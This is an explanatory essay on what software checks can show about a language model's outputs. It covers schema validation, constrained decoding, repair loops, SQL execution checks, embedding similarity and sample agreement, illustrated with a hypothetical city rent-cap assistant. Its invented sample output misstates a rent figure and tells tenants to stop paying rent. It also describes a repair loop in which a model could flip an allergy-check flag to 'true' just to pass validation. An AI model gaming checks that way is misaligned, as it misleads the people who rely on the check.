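# What checks can establish that a language model's outputs are neutral, faithful to sources and safe in production

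## What would it take to establish a property of a model's outputs?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one piece at a time. Companies and public bodies build these models into products that summarise documents, answer questions and fill in forms. Nobody can read every output before it reaches a user, so product teams usually have software check them. The software can confirm that an output has the expected layout, that its parts agree with one another and that no value looks absurd. Passing these checks is weak evidence that a text is politically neutral, matches the documents it summarises or will not hurt the people who act on it, all of which are much harder to establish.

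### A rent-cap assistant

Suppose a city is about to vote on a cap on rent increases and offers its residents an assistant built on a language model. The assistant takes three documents as input: the draft ordinance, a report on local rents from the city's housing office, and the transcript of a hearing at which landlords and tenants spoke. It returns its answer as JSON, a text format in which each value sits under a named field, so that the city's website can display the pieces separately. The fields are a summary, a list of claims (each with the identifier of a source document and a quotation from it) and a risk flag that should send worrying answers to a member of staff. Here is one output, invented for illustration and cut to a single claim:

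```json
{
  "summary": "Rents in the city rose 14% last year. Landlords say a cap would discourage repairs, while tenants told the hearing that rising rents had pushed families out of their neighbourhoods, that children had changed schools in the middle of the year, and that older residents were skipping medicine to cover the rent. A cap, they said, would let people plan. If your landlord raises your rent before the vote, stop paying it.",
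  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Rents in the city rose 14% last year.",
      "source_id": "housing-report",
      "quotation": "Average rents in the city rose 4% last year."
    }
  ],
  "risk_flag": "none"
}
```

The output satisfies every format rule. The required fields are present, the text fields contain text, the identifier belongs to one of the three documents, and the flag is set to "none", which is a permitted value.

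The summary puts the rise at 14%, but the housing report puts it at 4%. This is a failure of faithfulness, which requires the given source to support every claim in an output. The summary also gives the landlords one clause and the tenants most of a paragraph. By many definitions that is a failure of neutrality, which means not favouring one side of a contested question, although researchers define neutrality in several competing ways and equal space is only one of them. The last sentence is dangerous, since a tenant who follows it could face eviction. Safety in production means that harmful outputs are acceptably rare, and limited in severity, in the system as people use it. This definition includes both frequency and severity because risk depends on both. In the glossary of a pilot evaluation of AI applications, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines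 risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

Any of the faults can occur without the others. With the figure corrected and the advice deleted, the summary could still lean towards the tenants even if the transcript supported every sentence. A balanced summary can misstate the ordinance's section number, which makes it unfaithful but neither partisan nor likely to hurt anyone. The inflated rent figure is a less clear example of unfaithfulness alone, because it also helps the tenants' argument. A summary can also be balanced and faithful but still cause harm. If one speaker at the hearing urged tenants to withhold rent and another urged landlords to evict before the cap took effect, the summary could report both accurately, and some reader might take either as advice.

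New York City released a real assistant of roughly this kind in 2023, a chatbot to help business owners check local rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), tests by its reporters and the newsroom THE CITY in 2024 showed the bot suggesting that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The bot also told users that they could refuse cash, contrary to a 2020 city law. These outsiders found the errors by comparing the bot's answers with the law. Officials added disclaimers and improved some answers, and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken the bot down.

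### Faithfulness and factual correctness

A claim is factually correct if it is true of the world, whether or not a given source states it. Faithfulness and factual correctness don't imply each other. Suppose the housing office made a typing error and reported that rents rose 4% when they really rose 6%. A summary that repeats the 4% is faithful to the report but factually wrong, while one that gives 6% is correct but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the input says Google was founded in 2001, which is also correct but unfaithful.

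*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between whether a source supports a summary and whether the summary is true. Three annotators marked unsupported passages, which the field calls hallucinations, in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They found them in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the unsupported content added material that was not in the article, and over 90% of those additions were also false. The systems are long obsolete, and the rates do not carry over to current models. Some additions were true, as when an article discussed a London mayoral election without giving the year and a model correctly supplied 2016. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions where they improve the summary, and a news site might be too. A city that tells residents "this is what the documents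 contain" has less room to accept them, because a resident who looks for the claim in the housing report will not find it.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) defines these cases precisely, using D for the source document and E for knowledge of the world outside it. A sentence is supported when D implies it. It is a fabrication when D does not contradict it and neither D alone nor D and E together imply it. A sentence that follows only with the help of E falls between the two, and the paper labels it "Out-Dependent". For example, suppose the assistant adds that the mayor can veto the ordinance. If the city charter allows this but none of the three documents mentions it, the sentence is Out-Dependent. It fails the strict definition of faithfulness even though it is true.

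A checker needs only the three documents to test faithfulness, but must find a better authority than those documents to test factual correctness. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an authority can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. On a question like what rent caps do to housing supply, there may be no authority that both sides accept.

### Internal validation and external evidence

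Internal validation checks an output against the system's own rules or its other outputs. External evidence comes from comparing the output with something the system did not produce, such as a source document, human readers' judgements, or a record of what happened when people used the system.

Internal validation and external evidence differ in where the reference comes from, regardless of whether a person or a program does the comparing. A clerk who checks the JSON against a list of required fields is doing internal validation. A script that searches the housing report for the quotation is using external evidence, because the housing office wrote the report and the model did not. Bang and colleagues use "internal" differently, treating the input as a reference internal to the model because the model had access to it. Running the assistant five times and getting 14% each time is also internal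 validation, and a consistent misreading would pass it.

An outside reference is not sufficient by itself. The script searches only for the quotation, so it would pass the faulty output above, where the quotation is genuine but the claim beside it does not match.

The two kinds of check can give very different results. Providers can force an output into the required format by blocking, at each step, any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 invented restaurant orders and compared the resulting JSON with the correct answer for each order. With the format enforced, all four models produced correctly formatted output every time. But the strongest model got the order exactly right in 81.3% of cases, and the weakest wrongly accepted orders, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy, in 41.7% of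 cases. Li used a toy menu and one prompt, and cautions against treating these figures as rates for any actual restaurant.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in extracting values from documents, the task closest to the city's. The 21 models followed the required format almost perfectly, but on text the best model's values exactly matched the correct ones 83.0% of the time. Some of the remaining 17% are harmless mismatches, such as "United States" where the answer key has "American", but others are like the rent-figure error, where the value has the right type but is wrong.

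Checking an output by running it has the same limit. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) concerns models that turn questions into database queries. A failed run can expose a malformed query, but a well-formed query for the wrong question still returns an answer, and the database has no information about what the user meant.

### Counting a check's errors

A program that compares each claim with its source while the assistant is running has the right kind of reference. Its verdicts can still be wrong, and the city does not know how often until somebody counts. Counting requires a gold set, meaning a collection of outputs that qualified people have labelled. Suppose that trained readers label 500 of the assistant's summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and the city then runs its automatic check on the same 500:

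| Readers' label | Check passes it | Check flags it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithful | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Unfaithful | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that the check passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 40 of 400, or 10%. With only 100 bad outputs, the miss rate is a rough estimate, and these counts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

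The chance that a passed summary is unfaithful also depends on how common unfaithful summaries are. In the gold set, 20 of the 380 summaries that passed are unfaithful, about 5%. Suppose the live assistant writes 10,000 summaries and only 2% are unfaithful. The check would then pass 40 of the 200 unfaithful summaries, which is less than half a percent of the 8,860 passes. It would also flag 1,140 summaries for staff to read, of which 980 would be false alarms. These estimates assume that the live errors resemble those in the gold set. If the readers mostly saw wrong figures, and the live assistant mostly drops conditions from the ordinance ("only in buildings built before 1990"), the 20% miss rate does not transfer.

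Judging a check requires both its miss rate and its false alarm rate. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested five methods of comparing a text with its source that can run on a laptop. For each task, it set the methods' thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and measured the results on 2,000 others. On summaries, every method performed close to chance. The usual score is the probability that a method ranks a random unfaithful summary as more suspicious than a random faithful one, and it ranged from 0.469 to 0.574, where 0.5 is chance. Yet one method missed fewer than 1% of the unfaithful summaries, catching 99.1%, because it flagged nearly everything. Its published accuracy and precision imply a false alarm rate of about 98%.

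Part of the trouble was that one of the better detectors received only the first 800 characters of each source, while the median source had 3,458. Splitting the source into chunks and comparing every sentence with every chunk raised that detector's score from 0.567 to 0.683, but took roughly twenty times the computation. Finding this problem required labelled cases, because it would not have been visible in the detector's individual verdicts.

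A check validated against a gold set also depends on how the labellers defined the property. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to tests of language models. If the city tells its readers to call a summary neutral when both sides get the same number of words, a check that agrees with them perfectly establishes only that the word counts are equal, not that residents on either side would find the summary fair.

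### One output and all outputs

A reader can determine whether one summary is faithful to the housing report by comparing the two. But the city will want to know how often the assistant's summaries are unfaithful across everything residents ask. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two things a test score can mean: accuracy on the fixed questions in the test, and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly in the wider population.

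How much one output can establish depends on the property. One output can establish quite a lot about faithfulness. It can't fully establish neutrality, because some failures show only in comparison. The assistant might write a forceful letter to the council for a tenant and a weak one for a landlord, and each letter would look fine alone. Even-handedness means giving matched requests from opposing sides help of equal quality, so testing it takes at least two outputs. Safety in production depends on how often harmful outputs occur. The advice to stop paying rent shows that the assistant can produce a harmful output, but not whether this happens once in fifty conversations or once in five million.

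The failure rate also depends on who is asking and how they ask. NIST's pilot evaluation therefore separated model testing, which uses a fixed list of prompts, from red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, and field testing, in which people use it in realistic settings. A frightened tenant facing eviction may write prompts unlike any on the fixed list. Estimating failure rates for such use before release is hard.

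### Verification and validation

Engineers draw an older, related distinction between verification, which establishes that a product meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that it is fit for its intended use. The engineering association IEEE (2024) covers both in its standard 1012 for systems, software and hardware. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes its definitions from the quality-management standard ISO 9000 and adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's particular needs. The meanings of these terms are not yet settled for AI, and NIST was still inviting comments on them in its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

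Programmers routinely say "validation" for a check that JSON has the right fields, which is verification in the engineers' sense. The engineers' distinction also differs from the one between internal validation and external evidence. If the city's specification requires the cited document to support every claim, then verifying the assistant against its specification already takes external evidence. An assistant could meet that specification in full and still be unfit for its purpose, if residents read accurate summaries and come away with a wrong idea of what the cap would do to their own rent.

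In *HEPLocalAgent 1.0*, Singh and Vempati (2026) describe a program that turns plain-language requests into particle-physics simulations, and they separate several questions about its results. These are, in order, whether the model's output fits the expected format, whether the user's explicit choices were preserved, whether the workflow is consistent, whether the software produced the requested files, and whether the calculation answers the physics question. Success at one stage does not imply success at the next, and they say their software cannot check the last. They also tested the program on 96 deliberately problematic requests. In 57 cases, the program dropped part of the request, filled it in with a default or reinterpreted it, and the request still reached the step where a user is invited to approve the run.

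## What does conformance to a schema prove?

A schema is a machine-readable description of the form an output must take. The city's schema would require the fields `summary`, `claims` and `risk_flag`, make the first a string and the second a list, and restrict the flag to a few permitted values. Conformance proves only that an output meets these requirements, and only if the software can enforce the whole schema. A team can get conformance by restricting the model while it writes, or by checking the finished output and asking for repairs.

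### Restricting the model while it writes

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding filters the tokens first. The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates only the conforming texts. It then tracks the output's current position in the grammar, called the state, which determines which tokens may come next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then picks a token, updates the state and repeats until it picks the token that ends the output. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop and tests six programs that implement it.

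Write *p*(*v*) for the model's probability of token *v* given the text so far, and *A* for the set of tokens that the grammar allows in the current state. The new probability *q* is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{if } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the city's schema permits two values for the risk flag, "none" and "review", and the model has just written the opening quotation mark of that field. With invented numbers, and only three tokens in the running:

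| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after the filter |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| urgent | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| none | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| review | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |

The model put most of its probability on a warning, but the schema has no value for one. After filtering, the most likely flag is "none", so a summary that tells tenants to stop paying rent would probably reach residents without staff seeing it.

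The filter also works one token at a time, regardless of where an allowed token leads. Geng and colleagues give a toy example in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field that bars commas. With the comma blocked, the model might write a zero instead and end up with 890000, a valid number that is ten times too large.

### What the guarantee covers

If the software enforces the full schema and no length limit cuts the output short, the result will parse, contain the required fields, have the right types and use only permitted values where the schema lists them. For the city, this rules out a `source_id` that belongs to none of the three documents. It doesn't catch the wrong rent figure, because "14%" and "4%" are both valid strings.

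*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs conformed to the schema. With constraints, all of them did. Some content also improved, as two models that had been writing receipt prices as text gave the right prices once they could write only numbers. But another task called for both a web search and an email, and the smallest model always requested only the search. Its output still conformed because the schema required just one call. A different model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

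Blocking a malformed answer also doesn't produce the answer the user wanted. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), which tests circuits designed by language models, reports that one model replied to a request in conversational Spanish instead of JSON. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to output a circuit, but that circuit might have had a shorted power source. An ordinary schema wouldn't catch this fault because it lies in how the parts connect.

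### Why some schemas are hard to enforce

Most teams write their schemas in a standard language called JSON Schema. On the standard's website (JSON Schema, 2025), the company .txt, which sells constrained decoding, sorts the language's features by how much the software must keep track of. Types and lists of permitted values need only a finite set of states. Nested objects need a stack to match each opening brace with a closing one. Other features depend on content elsewhere in the output. For example, if the city barred duplicate claims, the software would have to compare each new claim with all the earlier ones while the model was still writing it. In December 2025, .txt was still working on support for this rule and for conditional ones.

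Features that are simple in theory can take a lot of computation in practice. A program that enforces a minimum list length may need a separate state for every count, and Geng and colleagues found that one popular program, Outlines, often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on schemas with such limits. Tokens add to the difficulty because they don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field.

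Software that can't enforce a schema may reject it, or accept it and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues counted both the schemas that a program accepted and those for which it produced conforming output. On schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields, OpenAI's service accepted only 9%, but its outputs conformed for essentially all of those. The open-source program XGrammar accepted 69% of the schemas and produced conforming output for 28%. In a separate test on the standard's official test suite, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of 45 feature categories. These figures date from January 2025 and the underlying models differed, so they can't be used to rank current products. Support was still incomplete in the tests for *STAGE* (2026), a method for training models to produce JSON from source texts, where XGrammar could process 798 of 851 schemas. A team that relies on constrained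 decoding should still run an ordinary validator on the result, because the software may enforce only part of a schema without warning.

### Checking afterwards and asking for repairs

A validator that runs on the finished output has access to all of it at once, so it can check for duplicate claims and apply conditional rules without special difficulty. If the output fails, the software sends the list of errors back to the model and requests a new version, up to a retry limit.

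Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared the two approaches on the 9,558 real schemas in JSONSchemaBench. They measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a method produced valid output. With GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's built-in constrained mode covered 50.2%, while free writing covered 86% on the first attempt and 94% after up to five retries with feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the constrained mode covered 77.9%, while free writing covered 91% at first and 98% after retries. They report that validation with feedback covered 95% of schemas overall and usually added one to three seconds per schema.

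Most of the advantage came from letting the models write freely. Retrying from scratch, with no error messages, reached 94% and 97%. Feedback clearly helped only on the larger schemas, by around six points on those with more than 500 fields. The benchmark also weights every schema equally. On the schemas for simple function calls, GPT-5 nano's constrained mode covered 97.0% and the feedback loop 98.8%. The city's schema has three top-level fields, so it probably belongs with these easy cases, and either approach should work.

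*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) applied a loop of validation and repair to medical records. It gave 320 invented clinical scenarios to each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and included the schema and two sample outputs in the prompt. A validator checked that fields were present, types were right, codes had the correct pattern and values came from the permitted lists. If it found errors, the model received a new prompt listing them, up to three times. Conformance rose from 854 of 960 outputs (89.0%) to 950 (99.0%). All of the gain came in the first two rounds, and no conforming output stopped conforming.

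Of the 106 initial failures, 102 were notation errors, such as "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID". Software can detect such errors reliably, and a model can usually fix them when told what is wrong. Shen did not assess whether the diagnoses or treatments were right, and a nonexistent billing code would have passed if it had the required format.

Two details of the design show how a repair loop can make an output worse. The schema required a flag for allergy checking to be "true", so the validator treated "false" as an error and returned the output for correction. A model can fix that error by changing the word, whether or not anybody has checked for allergies. The schema also allowed only five dosage units, which did not include the milligrams per kilogram per hour used in one output that never conformed. If the model had written "mg" instead, the output would have passed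 with a different dose.

### Valid calls and correct calls

Language models often use schemas to call tools, which are programs that the model runs by naming a function and supplying its arguments. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the validity and correctness of such calls separately on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test with known answers. A call counted as correct if it matched the expected function and arguments. The values below are proportions, and the last column covers requests that no available tool suited.

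| Model | Valid, without schema | Valid, with schema | Correct, without schema | Correct, with schema | Rightly made no call |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.460 |

Llama and Mistral already produced valid calls every time, and adding the schema left their correctness unchanged. For Qwen, validity rose by 15.5 points but correctness by only 5.5. Verma suggests that the extra correct calls had been right all along but in a form the checker couldn't read, though the published totals don't establish this. Mistral called a tool in more than half the cases where it should have called none, an error that a schema for well-formed calls doesn't prevent. These models are small and well behind the current frontier, so their accuracy rates are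 weak evidence about stronger models.

Verma excluded a fourth model because the checker misread the model's format. It scored real calls as invalid and calls it couldn't read as correct decisions not to call, so the validity figure of 0.205 resulted from the checker's error.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the first case here, apart from the toy ones, in which the constraint did harm. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid JSON, both when the prompt merely described the structure and when the decoder enforced it, but 91.5% were correct with the description and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes.

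Researchers disagree about how generally strict output formats hurt a model's performance. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that they hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help with classification. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt that poor prompts and badly designed schemas made this evidence unsound. .txt has a commercial interest in the answer, but others shared the criticism. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) called the rebuttal compelling but still concluded that structured outputs can hurt performance. Geng and colleagues then reran three of the disputed tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reasoning field before the answer. Constrained decoding did not hurt performance, and it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%.

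Verma later tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 problems from the same mathematics benchmark and found the opposite. Accuracy was 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the decoder enforced it. Both studies used the same model and benchmark, so the difference most likely comes from the prompt, the schema or the software. Enforcement lowered the accuracy of the other two models Verma tested by 1.2 and 4.4 points.

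Verma concludes that enforcing a format causes the drop in performance, while Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of the drop to asking for the format. They tested 72 combinations of six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt asked for the format and nothing enforced it. This is broader evidence than Verma's, which comes largely from one model. But enforcement can matter a great deal in particular cases. Forcing GPT-5.4 nano to write XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points, while forcing it to write JSON did no harm. With JSON, the three newer commercial models in the study lost little or nothing.

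In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) suggests that formatting lowers accuracy when a task already uses most of a model's capacity, which may explain much of this. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% accuracy with a long JSON template, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of Haiku's drop came from hitting the token limit, since it scored 84.0% when the limit was quadrupled. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without hitting the limit. The Sonnet result is uncertain because a later repeat with the same kind of template gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

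Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of structured output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constraints often helped models that had not been trained to follow instructions and frequently hurt models that had.

There is more agreement on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it answers. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17% with a template that held only the answer and 59% with one that also had a reasoning field. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which tests logical reasoning on recent inexpensive models, begins each part of its schema with free-text reasoning. It found no apparent loss of accuracy against a much simpler format, and only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a repair request. The city's schema puts the summary before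 the claims, so the assistant writes "14%" before it has copied out the sentence that contains "4%". Reversing the two fields might help, and would be very easy to test.

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with a single right answer, which summarising a hearing does not have. Format can also affect open-ended answers. When *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to pick any word, the number of distinct words fell from 52 in ordinary chat to 36 in JSON. If the city tests the assistant's faithfulness and neutrality in a chat window, it will be testing slightly different output from what its website shows residents.

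## What do semantic checks add, and where do they stop?

A semantic check tests what an output means. To catch a wrong rent figure that passes schema validation, it has to compare the figure with something else, such as another field, a database, a second answer to the same question or the model's own review. The comparison largely determines which errors the check can catch, and several popular checks compare a model's output only with other output from the same model.

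### Rules between fields

A rule takes two or more fields of one output and returns a pass or a fail. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives typical rules for invoices: the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the invoice date should come before the due date. The city could require every number in a claim to appear in the quotation beside it, which would flag the 14% in the faulty output. The program would need to compare complete numbers, because a plain text search for "4%" would also match "14%".

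Rules are most useful when the source contains the same information twice. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes a system that extracts budget tables for the Indian state of Karnataka and has no set of correct answers to check them against. The tables include totals as well as individual items, so if the system misreads one item, the items usually no longer add up to the total, and staff can trace the mismatch to a page and row.

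A rule can't test a missing value. The invoice system in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) skips any equation with an empty field, although it separately requires at least one line item and a total.

Rule-based checks also miss errors that affect both versions being compared. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a model extracts rules about dates from legal documents and translates them into Catala, a programming language for law. A compiler then recomputes the dates. If the model misread a date before the translation, both versions contain the same error, so they agree. The check did expose one duration that the model had misread because of scanning errors. But of the 45 documents compared, only 19 had any field that appeared in both versions.

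### Lookups

A lookup checks whether a name, identifier or value in the output appears in a list or document the model didn't write, so it brings in external evidence. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model writes rules about how an organisation works, and software checks that every activity in the rules exists in the organisation's event log. The city could use a similar lookup to confirm that the ordinance has a section 12. But the lookup would pass a claim about evictions that cites section 12 even if that section is about registration fees.

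Searching for a value has the same weakness. Suppose the housing report also contains a table in which rents rose 4% across all tenancies and 14% for new leases. If a claim says rents rose 14% across all tenancies, a search for "14%" succeeds even though that figure covers only new leases. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* reduces this problem by scoring a value higher when it appears near the expected label, such as "Total:". The city could look for the figure under the heading "all tenancies", but only if it knew in advance which heading each claim needed.

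### Running a generated query

Suppose the city also lets residents question a database of rents, and the model translates each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. An execution check runs the query and returns either rows or an error message. It catches broken syntax and columns that don't exist, but it passes any query that runs. If a resident asks which neighbourhoods had the largest rent increase, the model might write:

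```sql
SELECT neighbourhood
FROM rent_changes
WHERE year = 2025
ORDER BY increase DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The last line keeps only one row. If two neighbourhoods tie for first place, the query runs without an error message, but the resident learns about only one of them. *TAHOE* (2026) gives an example of this mistake.

Most wrong queries run without an error. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-4o's queries for 1,534 questions from a public benchmark, about 44% of which were wrong. Running the queries exposed only 3% of the wrong ones and flagged no correct ones. An error message is therefore a reliable sign that a query is wrong, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the query is right.

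Newer systems make fewer mistakes. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 515 of 547 difficult questions correctly when given carefully prepared descriptions of each database. Published error rates may also be somewhat too high. *DRL* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 50 queries that ran but were marked wrong, and attributes about a fifth of such failures to strict scoring, problems with the reference queries or ambiguous questions.

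These benchmarks come with reference queries, but a live service has none, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. Even matching a reference query's results doesn't prove that a query means the same thing, because the query above returns the right answer in a year without a tie.

An execution check also covers only the query, not the answer the model then writes for the user. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an assistant for Chicago's crime database. Explicit rules in the prompt raised the share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%, but four to six questions per run still returned wrong results. Retrying couldn't fix them because the queries had already passed validation. When a question called for a single number, only 47% of the answers repeated the number from the database exactly.

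### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with related content tend to get similar lists. A similarity check takes two texts, such as an answer and an approved version of it, and computes the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the lists point in almost the same direction, and the program passes any pair that scores above a chosen threshold. This check can catch an answer on the wrong topic, but it often passes an answer with the opposite meaning, because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

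*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a deployed guard meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction. The guard caught none of the 56 rewrites that did. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the 0.60 threshold for passing. The guard also passed all 15 harmless rewrites, so it approved every rewrite in the audit. Raising the threshold would barely have helped, since many harmful rewrites scored as high as harmless ones. The score was especially poor at distinguishing harmless rewrites from those that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and both of those changes matter a great deal in an ordinance.

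The test sets were small and had a single annotator. Embeddings do contain some information about meaning, since the two strongest models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when Frias compared ones that shared equally many words with the original. In ordinary writing, though, a reversal keeps most of the original words and a faithful paraphrase replaces them. With a stronger embedding model, the guard was still no better than guessing.

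Similarity checks are especially unreliable for numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on shared characters or tokens than on how close their values were. Such models may therefore rate "4%" and "14%" as similar because they differ by only one character. One wrong figure also has little effect on the overall score of a long summary, which Faujdar and Kadvani say partly explains the near-chance results on summaries. Their similarity check did use an outside reference, the source document, but the score was too coarse to find the error.

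### Agreement among samples

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling-based checks repeat the question several times and measure how much the answers agree. The idea is that a model without the relevant information will guess, and its guesses will vary. The simplest version, self-consistency, returns the most common answer and uses the share of samples that gave it as a confidence score.

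Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions but not for sentences, where "rents rose 4%" and "there was a 4% increase in rents" should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the procedure. The program draws *K* answers, and a smaller model then decides for each pair whether each answer implies the other. If so, both go into the same group. The program takes *p*(*c*), the share of answers in group *c*, and computes

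$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

*H* is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. With ten samples and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.30. Suppose the city asks its assistant ten times how much rents rose last year:

| The ten answers | *H* | Most common answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Ten say 4% | 0 | Right |
| Ten say 14% | 0 | Wrong |
| Seven say 14%, three say 4% | 0.61 | Wrong |
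| Five say 4%, three say 14%, two say 9% | 1.03 | Right |

In the second row, the model read the new-leases column of the housing report every time. The answers form one group, so *p* = 1 and *H* = −1 × log 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Drawing more samples won't help if the model keeps misreading the table in the same way. The last row has the highest entropy, although its most common answer is right, so a strict threshold would produce a false alarm.

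Repeated errors like this are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model answered questions about short passages, it gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many or slightly more that repeated in every sample. When the frontier models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) got a question wrong on the US law-school admission test, they usually chose the same wrong answer all five times. A majority vote over GPT-5's five samples corrected only 18 of 1,037 questions.

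High agreement can therefore be misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples on hard science and mathematics questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were chosen to be hard, so this rate won't carry over to the city's assistant. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

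Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and majority voting removed about a quarter of the errors on that test in both modes. A reasoning model may well be the better choice for the city, but disagreement between its samples will be a weaker warning of the errors that remain.

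Several recent studies use AUROC, a ranking score in which 0.5 is chance, to measure how well semantic entropy detects errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) covers short answers from small models, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) covers questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception. Tan and colleagues separated errors that appeared in all 15 samples from errors that varied. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, including summaries and answers based on retrieved documents.

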